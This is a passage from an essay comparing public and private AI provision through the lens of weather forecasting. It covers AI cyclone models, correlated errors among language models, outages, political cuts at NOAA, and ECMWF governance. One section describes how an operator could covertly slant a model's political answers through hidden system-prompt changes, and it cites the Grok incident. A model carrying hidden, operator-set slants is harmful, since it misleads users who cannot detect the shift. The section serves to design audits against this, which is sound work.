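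Training on different data can correct the bias. DeepMind trained its model on about 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and only about 10 megabytes of records on nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The combination made both its wind and track forecasts accurate. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut its AI model's wind error by two-thirds in tests on 2025 storms. The correction does not yet cover the sets of forecasts that hurricane forecasters mostly use.

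A gap in the data can do more harm than a bias. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested what happens when a storm is stronger than any in the training data. They trained an AI model called FourCastNet on five versions of ERA5 for the years 1979 to 2015:

| Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The full record | Normal training |
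| No tropical cyclones of about Category 3 or above | To make Category 5 storms unprecedented |
| A random quarter removed, but all strong cyclones kept | To check whether having less data mattered |
| No strong cyclones in the western Pacific | To test learning from other oceans |
| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | The same |

They trained five copies on each version, each starting from different random weights, and tested the resulting 25 models on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023.

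The models trained without strong cyclones forecast ordinary global weather, and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms, about as well as the fully trained ones. But they could not forecast the storms' strength. When a storm was about to intensify, they forecast that it would reach roughly the maximum strength in their training data and then almost stop strengthening. When it was already stronger than that, they forecast that it would weaken. The models trained without a random quarter of the data did nearly as well as the fully trained ones, so the missing storms caused the failure.

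In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and their output gave no sign of the error. The usual global scores would not have exposed it either. Comparing the five copies would not have helped, because they all made the same error. Retraining a model from a new random start does not protect against errors of this kind.

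The models whose training data lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean did much better, because they could learn from similar storms elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, since different physical processes drive them.

Sun and colleagues tested one AI model on one kind of disaster, though they expect similar models to behave the same way. Models in daily use have been trained on data that includes Category 5 storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent AI models on 178 cyclones, and the two in operational use beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. This is encouraging for storms like those in the record, but it is weaker evidence about storms more extreme than any in it. Because such storms are possible, a centre has good reason to keep its physics-based model running beside the AI one, even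 if the AI model is better on most days.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Users of language models can get a second opinion too, by asking several models and taking the most common answer. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on 2.8% of questions. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time.

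Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They used existing results from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

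Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying the best model from each of several firms is therefore likely to provide less independence than buyers hope.

Some of the agreement may be harmless. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will all give the correct answer, and the leaderboard will count it as a shared mistake. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so chance is a low baseline for agreement. The figures show that the models are far from independent, but they cannot be used as r in the formula without adjustment.

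It can be hard for a customer to judge whether two models are independent. A Google model and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. If the two share a base model, a customer who bought both as a precaution would have two nearly identical models.

Shared errors also make models less reliable for checking one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

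They also simulated hiring, with each employer using a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewing the top quarter. If 20 employers had picked interviewees at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview. With language models, about 20% got none. Good models should partly agree about who suits a job, so not all of the difference is error. But an applicant whom one model wrongly ranks low has less chance of finding an employer whose model disagrees.

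In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of about 12,000, so no method of voting among those models could have answered them correctly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites *Nine judges, two effective votes*, a study of panels of AI judges. By the formula for averages, nine models are equivalent to only two independent ones when the correlation between their errors is about 0.44.

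### When a public model adds diversity

Many developers save money by adapting an existing base model instead of training their own, and a good free public model would encourage more of them to do so. Adaptation can change a model's style and add specialised knowledge, but many of the base model's weaknesses are likely to remain.

Suppose 100 hospitals each use a model that has a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in any year. If the hospitals use 100 unrelated models, about one hospital a year has a fault, and it can send patients to the others. If they all use versions of one base model, most years have no faults, but about once in a century every hospital has the fault at once. The average number of faults is the same, but in the second case the hospitals can't send their patients to one another.

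A common base also has advantages, because more people test it and one correction can fix a fault for everyone. If that testing cut the chance of a fault to 0.1%, the average harm would be a tenth as large. That could justify a common base for homework help, but for hospitals or emergency services, even a small chance of simultaneous failure may be too much.

Whether a public model adds diversity depends on how its developer makes it and on what it replaces. A model trained from scratch has the best chance of making different mistakes, especially if its training text differs from that of the leading companies. Apertus is promising because much of its training text is not in English. A government could test this by giving the public model and the leading private ones the same questions and publishing how often they choose the same wrong answer.

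By contrast, a public project that adapts a company's open-weight model, as Singapore's now does, may serve its target languages well but keeps some of that company's errors. A public service that runs the company's model unchanged gives users another supplier but no independent check on the model's answers. Even an independent public model reduces diversity if every ministry, school and hospital has to use it instead of the several models they would have chosen.

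The risk of shared errors complicates the case for pooling money. Britain, France and Germany run their own global models alongside ECMWF's. American hurricane forecasters use both ECMWF's model and Britain's because their errors differ, so models that look wasteful in a budget can still be useful. For language models, two or three well-funded projects with different training data and methods would be a reasonable compromise, because separate projects in every country would each be too weak and a single European model would leave no public alternative.

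### When the service disappears

Even a perfectly accurate model is useless to people who cannot access it. Dark Sky, an American weather company, ran a popular app that forecast rain minute by minute and sold forecasts to developers through an API. Apple bought the company in March 2020 and stopped accepting new API customers. It closed the Android app that summer and the API at the end of March 2023.

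Apple offered a replacement, WeatherKit, but it used a different format, so customers had to change their software. Those who did not want to depend on Apple could use Pirate Weather, which an independent programmer, Alexander Rey, had built to supply NOAA's free forecasts in Dark Sky's old format. He could do this because NOAA's data and models were public. Public access made a substitute much cheaper to build, although it did not keep Dark Sky open.

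Dark Sky's existing API customers had three years to prepare. AI customers may get much less notice, as happened in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

Public services fail too, though usually for a shorter time. In September 1999 a fire disabled the National Weather Service's main supercomputer, and the agency fell back on smaller machines and other centres' models. In September 2012 the main weather satellite for the eastern United States broke down, and NOAA switched to a spare already in orbit. On 30 March 2021 a network failure cut off access to the forecasts and warnings on the weather service's websites.

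Apple could close Dark Sky for good because it no longer wanted the business. The weather service has a legal duty to forecast, so it had to repair its systems. That duty is an advantage of public provision, but it does not guarantee quality, because staffing cuts can make a service worse even while the agency keeps it open.

A second provider protects users from outages only if the two do not fail for the same reason. Suppose each of two services is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if half of each service's downtime comes from outages at a cloud company that hosts both, they will be down at once for about 44 hours a year.

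Weather forecasting is about to have a dependency of this kind. Google DeepMind already supplies one of the models in the hurricane consensus, and NOAA plans to run its own models in Google's cloud by the end of 2027. Unless the contract provides for a backup elsewhere, a serious failure at Google could disable both NOAA's models and DeepMind's, leaving forecasters with the European ones. A public language model on a commercial cloud would have the same weakness if the private models it was meant to back up ran on that cloud too.

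### What counts as a fallback

A government can use a stored copy of a model's weights as a fallback only if enough chips are available to run it when a large private service fails and demand jumps. The public service in the earlier cost estimates, if sized for short questions, could handle only 100,000 agent tasks a day, or one for every hundred users. A public fallback would therefore need reserve capacity and a list of users to serve first, such as hospitals and emergency services.

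The fallback model would also have to be good enough at the particular job. An older public model that answers tax questions well might be unable to take over a half-finished programming project, so an average score on general tests is not enough to judge it. The hospital in the first example should test the fallback on its own past cases, including rare and serious ones, because the cyclone models trained without strong storms still did well on ordinary weather.

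Switching to the fallback has to be quick. If both models accept requests in the same format, as the Pirate Weather and Dark Sky services did, programmers do not have to rewrite their software during an outage. But two language models can respond differently to the same instructions, so staff should also send some real work through the fallback every week and compare the results. Hurricane forecasters already see all the models in their consensus several times a day and know how each tends to go wrong.

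The kind of failure determines how different the fallback must be. If a provider's computers stop working, the same open-weight model on another company's machines is enough, and may be the best choice because its behaviour is familiar. If the model itself has a dangerous fault, the hospital needs one with a different base and, as far as possible, different training data. The hospital also needs a licence that the first company cannot cancel, and permission to send patients' records to the new provider.

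Keeping all this ready costs money even in years when nobody needs it. For some jobs, a cheaper fallback is people who can still do the work themselves. A hospital that uses a model to sort patients could have its nurses sort them without it one day a month. This would keep the nurses in practice and show how many extra staff the hospital would need during an outage.

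## Political and budgetary control

A weather service usually repairs a broken computer within hours or days, but the effects of government cuts can last for years, and users cannot simply switch to a backup. The United States has been making such cuts since 2025, which provides a test of how well a public forecaster survives them.

### The cuts at the American weather agency

In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed about 880 NOAA employees, most of them still on probation. In March it moved to eliminate over 1,000 more jobs, as Skinner reports. NOAA's National Weather Service lost more than 600 people (Harvey 2026, *National Weather Service in 'transition' as hurricane season begins*), about 15% of its staff (CBS News, *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data*). Many of those who left were experienced forecasters, engineers and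 radar technicians who took early retirement.

Some forecast offices cut their balloon launches from two a day to one, and others stopped for a time. By June 2026 most had gone back to two, but some still missed launches and others launched later in the day than before. The timing matters because weather services around the world launch their balloons at the same time to give global models simultaneous readings.

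The weather service later got permission to hire 450 people. By June 2026 it had hired about 274 and was still more than 300 short of its staffing at the start of 2025. It hoped to add about 150 more by the end of September, which would close at most half the gap. Most of the new jobs were entry-level, so the agency's level of experience was recovering more slowly than its headcount.

These losses are well documented, but their effect on forecasts is uncertain. Deadly tornadoes struck southern Michigan in March 2026 although the weather service had issued no tornado watch. In April several tornadoes crossed central Kansas after the service had earlier predicted almost no chance of tornadoes that day. Forecasters also missed tornadoes before the cuts, and two days are too few to show that misses have become more common. No one has shown that the cuts worsened the Texas floods of 2025.

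The strongest evidence of harm comes from Alan Gerard, a meteorologist who retired from NOAA in 2025 after 35 years. He found that the agency's global model was less accurate in 2025 than in 2024. The weather service disputes that its models have declined overall. Even if Gerard is right, the weather may have been harder to predict in 2025.

The agency could test the effect of the missing balloons with a data-denial experiment, a method forecasting centres often use. It would rerun the forecasts from a period when every balloon flew, leaving out the launches that offices later dropped, and measure how much worse the forecasts became. Harvey reports that the agency had not done a detailed study, and a staff shortage leaves fewer people to do one.

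### A closed website and a smaller satellite programme

The administration also shut down NOAA's website for explaining climate science to the public. *Ex-NOAA employees re-create a valuable climate data site shut down by Trump* (Neuman, 2026) reports that former employees have built a replacement. Federal employees' work is generally free of copyright in the United States, which makes rebuilding a site like this much easier. But the new site has no official standing and no claim on the federal budget.

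The most expensive change concerns satellites. A geostationary satellite circles the Earth once a day above the equator, so it always sees the same part of the planet and can watch a storm continuously. NOAA has four in orbit, two in use and two as backups (Gardner, 2026, *Cuts to Satellite Program Add “Uncertainty” and “Risk,” Suggests GAO Report*). The GeoXO programme is to replace them from 2032.

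The Commerce Department, NOAA's parent, ordered a redesign of GeoXO in August 2025 and approved the new plan in April 2026:

| GeoXO | Original plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 6 | 4 |
| Instruments | 5 | 2 |
| Estimated cost, 2020–2055 | $19.6 billion | $13 billion |

The expected saving is $6.6 billion, or about $190 million a year over 35 years. The administration said the original programme's costs were unsustainable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NOAA’s Future Geostationary Extended Observations (GeoXO) Mission*. *Trump Admin Cuts to Satellite Program Could Undermine Weather Forecasting* (Rosenberg, 2026) cites a CNN report of another motive, limiting the satellites' use in climate research. Both motives could be real. The original plan would have been NOAA's largest purchase ever, so even an administration with no interest in climate policy might have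 wanted to shrink it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the redesign. Its *Geostationary Weather Satellites* warns of a period without a spare satellite, although NOAA's policy requires two working satellites and a spare. GAO expects the present spare to wear out in October 2032, some months before the first GeoXO satellite is due to be in full working order. If either working satellite failed in that period, NOAA would lose part of its coverage.

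If the gap lasts four months and each of the two working satellites has a 3% chance of failing in any year, the chance of losing at least one during the gap is about 2 × 3% × 4/12, or 2%. That is small, but the loss could come during a hurricane season. The risk also depends on the launch date, and GAO does not attribute all of it to the redesign.

GAO also found it "unclear whether GeoXO will improve, or even continue," what the present satellites can do. Gerard (2026) notes in *Government Accountability Office releases report on NOAA’s geostationary satellite program* that mapping lightning from orbit is one of the abilities at stake. The $13 billion figure is also uncertain, because NOAA has not completed an independent estimate of the new cost. NOAA accepted GAO's recommendations, which include better plans for a gap in the data.

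Any harm from this decision would come at least six years from now, when the people who made it will probably have left office. A public AI programme could suffer in the same way if a government cancelled a new computer or stopped collecting training data. The existing model would keep working for a while, and few users would notice the cut until they needed a better model.

### How Congress responded

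The agency has had strong support in Congress, including from the president's party. In January 2026 Congress rejected many of the cuts the White House had requested for that budget year. In November the Senate's spending committee published a draft for 2027 in which it again refused to abolish NOAA's research office. The draft would keep NOAA's funding flat or raise it slightly, and add $6.5 million for hiring at the weather service, according to Gerard (2026) in *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*. Gerard worries that the extra money would go mainly to meteorologists, when the agency also needs technicians to keep its radars and communications running.

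On 10 November 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill known as the Weather Act. It would make NOAA assess its staffing needs and write a five-year workforce plan, protect certain forecasting and warning jobs from hiring freezes, and require a new national radar network by September 2037. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that it would cost about $2.9 billion over five years.

*Senate unanimously passes the Weather Act reauthorization bill* (Gerard, 2026) explains that the bill authorises programmes but does not fund them. A later Congress could pass smaller budgets without repealing it. The House had not yet passed the bill in early December. Senate leaders expect it to do so before this Congress ends in January 2027. According to Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings* (2026), the bill was not among those listed for a House vote in the week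 of 8 December, though the schedule left room for additions. A similar bill passed the House in 2024 and then stalled in the Senate.

The support is real but slow to take effect. The administration dismissed hundreds of people in a few weeks, and more than a year later the weather service had replaced fewer than half of those it lost.

A public language model might have fewer defenders than NOAA. Every member of Congress represents people who need storm warnings, and the private companies that use NOAA's data want the agency to survive. If most voters already had a private chatbot, fewer of them would complain when the public one got worse. Its best defenders would probably be schools, researchers and firms that had built products on it.

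### Hurricane Dorian

Politicians can also pressure a public body over what it tells people. On 1 September 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the United States, President Trump wrote on Twitter that Alabama and other states would most likely be hit harder than expected. The official forecast showed the storm turning north along the Atlantic coast. About 20 minutes after Trump's post, the National Weather Service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, told the public that Dorian would not affect the state.

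Three days later the president showed reporters a forecast map on which someone had used a black marker to extend the danger area into Alabama. On 6 September NOAA issued an unsigned statement criticising the Birmingham office for speaking in absolute terms, which NOAA said did not match the probabilities in the official forecasts. Dorian came ashore in North Carolina that day and missed Alabama.

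NOAA's statement had a small basis in fact, because some official maps had shown a slight chance of strong winds in part of Alabama. The two claims can be compared using the Brier score, whose expected value rises by the square of the gap between the forecast and the true chance. Suppose the true chance was 5%. The Birmingham office's claim of no chance would add 0.05², or 0.0025. If the president's "most likely" means at least 60%, his claim would add at least 0.55², or about 0.3, roughly 120 times as much as the claim for which NOAA rebuked the office.

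Two inquiries reported in 2020. A panel of the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises the government, found that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, and its communications chief had violated the agency's scientific integrity policy. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that the White House had asked for a correction or an explanation, and that the department had then led a flawed process that discounted the weather service. She also concluded that the statement did not serve NOAA's interests.

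The integrity policy gave employees a way to complain and led to a public finding nine months after the statement, but it did not prevent the statement. The finding did not end Jacobs's career, and he is now NOAA's administrator.

Neither inquiry found that anyone had changed the forecast itself. That would have been difficult because many people work on each forecast, other countries publish their own, and the storm's actual path is known within days. The pressure instead affected something easier to change, a press statement about the forecast.

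### Thirty-five governments instead of one

ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, does not depend on any single government. A treaty created it, and its member states govern it through a council in which each has a vote. The council adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority, and the states in that majority must also provide at least two-thirds of the contributions. Small countries therefore cannot impose a budget on the large ones that pay most of it, and a few large countries cannot pass one alone.

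If a state that paid a fifth of the contributions left, ECMWF would lose about £12.5 million a year, or 14% of its core spending in 2024. The loss would be painful, but the other states could make up the difference or plan for a smaller budget. NOAA gets nearly all its money from one government, so its prospects can change with a single election.

Britain also remained a member of ECMWF under the treaty when it left the European Union, because ECMWF is not an EU body. But ECMWF opened an office in Bonn to keep its work for the EU on EU territory.

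Sharing control among many governments also makes it harder for any one of them to interfere with forecasts. A minister who wanted a milder forecast before a holiday weekend would have to persuade an international staff who do not work for any one country. Most other member countries would have no reason to help, and their weather services would notice the change.

This protection is slow to set up and change. European governments signed the treaty in 1973, it came into force in 1975, and the centre began regular forecasts in 1979. In 2005 the members agreed to amend the treaty so that more countries could join, but every member had to ratify the change, which took until 2010. The council voted in 2019 to open the forecast data, and doing so took almost six years.

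ECMWF has moved much faster when it could adopt new science without changing its treaty. Its members funded a machine-learning programme in 2023, and it had an AI model in daily use by early 2025. A joint public AI laboratory could work in the same way, under a treaty that set the rules for funding and voting but left staff free to choose their methods. But if governments began negotiating such a treaty today and took as long as ECMWF did, they might release their first model in about 2032.

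Member states would also find it harder to agree on a language model than on a weather forecast. Turkey and France both belong to ECMWF, and neither has any reason to dispute a temperature forecast. If they shared a language model, someone would have to decide how it described the killing of Armenians in 1915, which French law recognises as a genocide and the Turkish government denies was one. The members would probably settle on a cautious summary of both positions or have the model decline to answer. That would protect users from one government's propaganda, but it would make the model less useful on the questions where users most need a clear account of the evidence.

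### A model that answers political questions

David Sacks, an investor whom President Trump made his adviser on AI, objected to government AI in June 2026, during the debate over public ownership. In 2025 he had described the danger as "Orwellian" AI, which distorts its answers and rewrites history to suit the people in power. A government that owned a popular model could make it do this, and the Dorian episode suggests that some officials would cooperate.

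A president could interfere with a public model less visibly than with a hurricane map. Whoever runs a model can add a few lines to its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each user's question. Each user sees only their own answers, and a model's wording varies from one answer to the next, so a slightly more favorable account of a government's tax policy would look like ordinary variation.

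The effect can still be large. Suppose a model's answers about a policy favour the government 50% of the time, and a hidden change raises this to 53%. If 10 million people each ask one such question a week, the government gains 300,000 favourable answers a week. To have a good chance (80%) of detecting the change, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs roughly this many answers from each version:

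16 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) / 0.03² ≈ 4,400

An institute with access to both versions can easily run this test, but an ordinary user cannot. The test can show that the answers have changed, but not which version was fair.

People may not notice that a model has influenced them. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a language model that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those who had this help argued for that side more often, and their answers to a later survey moved the same way. The experiment measured opinions only shortly after the writing, so the effect may have faded.

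Advocates of public AI reply to Sacks that a public option leaves the private models in place, so people who distrust the government's model can use another. Sanders, Schneier and Eisen also argue that private owners have their own interests and that the public cannot vote them out. The audits and version archive that Tan and colleagues propose would let evaluators make the comparison above.

Competition is a good answer for adults at home, but a weaker one for pupils whose school uses only the public model. The point about private owners is supported by an incident in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and then published its prompts. Users caught the change within hours because it was so crude, but a subtler one might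 have lasted for months.

Governments can also influence the content of models they don't own. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. If an agency cancels a contract because a model breaks these rules, the company must pay for the model's removal.

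The order covers only what the government buys. It lets companies comply partly by disclosing their system prompts and tests, which could help outside evaluators. But companies may prefer to train one model for everyone, so a rule for federal buyers can change the model other people use. A later administration could also keep the demand for neutrality but name a different example of dogma.

China exerts much more political control over models. Its 2023 rules require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and officials test models before companies can offer them. Many of these models, though privately built, do not answer questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

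### Government control over private releases

The American government has also stopped companies from offering models at all. A June 2026 executive order asked developers to join a voluntary framework under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

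Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's framework amounts to licensing in practice. A formal licence usually comes with published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. A company that depends on officials' goodwill has none of these, and may agree to requests that the law does not support. The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

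Governments have good reasons to inspect dangerous models before release, as they do with new medicines. Under an informal system, however, outsiders cannot tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. Withdrawing a model without warning can harm customers even when the government has good reasons.

Private ownership therefore gives less protection from the state than Sacks's objection implies. An American public model would not solve this problem either, since the same government would control it. A hospital worried about another order like the one in June would do better with a model run in another country, or with weights it has already downloaded.

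### Matching safeguards to failures

Supporters of public AI often propose four safeguards against political interference, and each works against a different kind of failure.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty body with many funders | One government cuts the budget or dictates the content | Slow to create and amend |
| Independent board | A minister dismisses staff or orders a statement | Politicians may choose or remove the members |
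| Funding for several years | A sudden cut in the yearly budget | Legislators can take the money back |
| Published weights | The owner closes the model or secretly changes it | No money for running or replacing the model |

An independent board would have helped most in the Dorian case. If NOAA's leaders had answered to a board with fixed terms, the Commerce Department could not have ordered the statement so easily. A board that employed the staff could also have refused to carry out the dismissals of 2025, but it would not have replaced missing money.

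Multi-year funding helps with projects such as GeoXO, which last longer than any government. But advance funding and a separate board can both fail, as they did in American public broadcasting. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal money to local stations, had its own board, and Congress normally approved its funding two years ahead to protect it from political pressure. In April 2025 President Trump tried to remove three of its five directors. In July Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved, and the corporation later closed. Advance funding had protected the corporation from hostile presidents for decades, but that protection ended when a majority in Congress agreed with the president.

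A treaty would have been harder to undo, because one country's legislature cannot spend or cancel the other members' contributions. It is therefore the strongest protection for the budget, and it suits European countries that already share ECMWF. A country that wants a public model within two years will have to start with a national board and a multi-year budget, and could invite other governments to join later.

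Publishing the weights is the cheapest safeguard and the quickest to adopt. It would let people restore a public model that a government had shut down, as NOAA's former staff did with the climate website. Outsiders can also correct a model's slant. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid, and published the new version. But anyone can add a slant in the same way, so users still have to trust whoever supplies their copy.

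The weights also do not reveal the system prompt, which is where Grok's problem arose. A public service should therefore publish its prompt, date every change and keep the old versions available. An outside body could run the published model with the published prompt, ask it several thousand political questions, and compare its answers with those from the official service. A consistent difference would suggest that the operator was not using the model or prompt it had published.

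Even with these safeguards, someone has to pay for the next model. A rescued copy can keep answering questions for years, but on its own it contains no information about laws passed after its training. A group of former employees is unlikely to have $15 million for the computing needed to train a successor.

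## Who innovates when the base is public

The biggest recent advance in weather forecasting came from companies that trained AI models on records governments had already paid for. Public forecasting centres then adopted the method, and the American centre did so by adapting a company's model.

### From public records to private models

The companies needed a long, consistent record of past weather, and they got one from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. ECMWF made it by running decades of old observations, 12 hours at a time, through the version of its physics-based model it used in 2016, as Alet and colleagues describe in the supplement to their paper on Google's hurricane model.

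Forecasting centres keep changing their models, so a program trained on the estimates ECMWF made at the time could treat a model upgrade in 1995 as a change in the weather. ECMWF avoided this problem by using one version of its model throughout.

ERA5 now gives hourly estimates of the weather back to 1940, according to *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026). Most developers use the data only from 1979 onward, because by then satellites had begun to fill the gaps over the oceans. The European Union's Copernicus programme, which paid for ERA5, requires its data to be free, so companies could use ERA5 years before ECMWF stopped charging for its current forecasts.

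In 2018 Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer of ECMWF explored whether a neural network could forecast global weather. But researchers and companies outside the centre built the first AI models that beat physics-based models on many standard scores, as ECMWF's staff acknowledge in *AIFS* (2024).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | ECMWF releases ERA5 back to 1979 |
| February 2022 | Nvidia and partners publish FourCastNet; Ryan Keisler publishes a model built alone |
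| November 2022 | Huawei publishes Pangu-Weather |
| December 2022 | Google DeepMind publishes GraphCast |
| October 2023 | ECMWF starts running an experimental AI model, AIFS, four times a day |
| May 2024 | Microsoft publishes Aurora |
| February 2025 | AIFS becomes an official ECMWF forecast |
| June 2025 | The US National Hurricane Center starts using AI models in its forecasts |
| December 2025 | NOAA introduces its own AI model, AIGFS |

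Huawei reported that Pangu-Weather beat ECMWF's main forecast on every variable it tested. Google reported that GraphCast beat it on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time.

The companies were probably first because they had more machine-learning specialists and no existing forecasting system to look after. Computing power does not explain their lead. Google trained GraphCast on 32 of its chips in about four weeks, which would cost roughly $54,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour, and Keisler needed one chip for less than a week. ECMWF could have afforded either training run, and it had made the training data.

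*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compares ten AI weather models, including ones from Huawei, Google, Microsoft and ECMWF itself. All ten were trained mainly on ERA5. Other reanalyses exist, including American and Japanese ones, so AI forecasting might have arrived without ERA5, though probably later or in a weaker form.

### What goes in and what comes out

AIFS is a good example of how these models work, because ECMWF has published the details. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, explain that the model takes in two descriptions of the atmosphere, one for the present and one for six hours earlier. Each gives the temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at 13 levels, along with conditions at the surface. The model puts out the same quantities for six hours later, and adds some that it does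 not take in, such as rain and cloud:

state in 6 hours = f(state now, state 6 hours ago)

The program then uses the result as input for the next step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes about two and a half minutes on one chip.

Training has two phases. In the first, the computer adjusts the weights of f to reduce the squared difference between its output and ERA5 for the years 1979 to 2022. Those 44 years contain only about 64,000 six-hourly states of the atmosphere, and a company cannot buy more because nobody can make new observations of past weather. In the second phase, the model forecasts up to three days ahead from its own output, and the computer compares the results with the estimates ECMWF made for its daily forecasts between 2016 and 2022.

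ECMWF did this training in about three days on Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. The model learned from 16 examples at a time and each copy of it occupied four chips, which suggests 64 chips in all:

64 × 72 hours ≈ 4,600 chip-hours

At $2.50 an hour, the final run would cost about $12,000, less than a thousandth of the estimated computing cost of Apertus, the Swiss public language model. The $12,000 excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of ERA5.

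Training on squared errors has a drawback, which helps to explain why early AI models were poor at forecasting how strong a hurricane would get. Suppose a storm with winds of 100 knots is equally likely to be at point A or point B, and the other point will be calm. A forecast of 100 knots at A is perfect half the time. The other half, it is wrong at both points, so its expected squared error is

½ × 0 + ½ × (100² + 100²) = 10,000

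If a storm is equally likely to bring 100-knot winds to either of two points and no wind to the other, a forecast of 50 knots at both has a squared error of 50² + 50² = 5,000 wherever the storm goes. A forecast of 100 knots at one point and none at the other has an error of 0 if it is right and 100² + 100² = 20,000 if it is wrong, which averages 10,000. The blurred forecast gets the better average score, although it describes a weaker storm than either possibility. Google's hurricane model adds random noise to produce many different forecasts, each of which can contain a strong storm.

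These models need the public system both for training and every time they run. ERA5 appears about five days late, so a real-time forecast must start from an estimate of the atmosphere that ECMWF or NOAA has just made from fresh observations. That estimate differs slightly from ERA5, and the difference can grow as the model is run repeatedly on its own output, according to *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*. The second phase of AIFS's training helps it handle this difference.

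Researchers are trying to forecast without a physics-based starting point. In March 2025 Anna Allen of Cambridge University and colleagues described Aardvark, a model that produces forecasts directly from observations. It beat the American global model on many variables with about a tenth of the usual observations. But it was still trained on ERA5 and used public observations.

### How the public centres caught up

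ECMWF had an experimental AI model running less than a year after Google published GraphCast. In the meantime, it tested the companies' models and put their forecasts on its website. It also built Anemoi, free tools that national weather services can use to make their own AI models. One result is Bris, a regional model. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) reports that Bris already forecasts temperature better than operational physics-based systems.

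The public centre has also made improvements. An early version of AIFS sometimes forecast negative rainfall, as did other AI models. Moldovan and colleagues added a final step during training that turns any negative value into zero. This also helped the model tell wet places from dry ones, because it no longer had to output exactly zero for dry places. They also added soil moisture, sunshine at ground level and wind speed at 100 metres, which matter to people who watch for drought or run solar and wind farms. These changes were less important than the companies' original breakthrough, but they made the method more useful to people who rely on public forecasts.

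NOAA took a shorter route by starting from GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model whose weights Google had published in 2023. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, describe the result, AIGFS, as an AI imitation of the American global model. According to NOAA's *Change Log*, the agency trained GraphCast further on American and European data and changed the training score to reduce the blurring problem.

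NOAA's AI weather model, AIGFS, uses up to 99.7% less computing than its physics-based counterpart, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). Its AI ensemble, AIGEFS, stays accurate 18 to 24 hours further ahead than the physics-based ensemble. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that a hybrid of the two ensembles does better than either, so the physics-based forecasts still improve the combined forecast. NOAA measured all these gains itself.

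### Google's hurricane forecasts

The strongest evidence that a company can outdo the public centres comes from hurricanes. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (August 2026) reports that, for storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

The official scores for 2025, which Cangialosi and colleagues compiled at the National Hurricane Center, provide a check on newer storms:

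| Average error three days ahead, 2025 | Atlantic track (km) | Eastern Pacific track (km) | Atlantic wind (knots) | Eastern Pacific wind (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 123 | 84 | 14.6 | 12.9 |
| Official human forecast | 151 | 97 | 14.6 | 10.5 |
| Corrected consensus | 162 | 106 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| ECMWF physics-based model | 190 | 131 | 29.6 | 20.3 |
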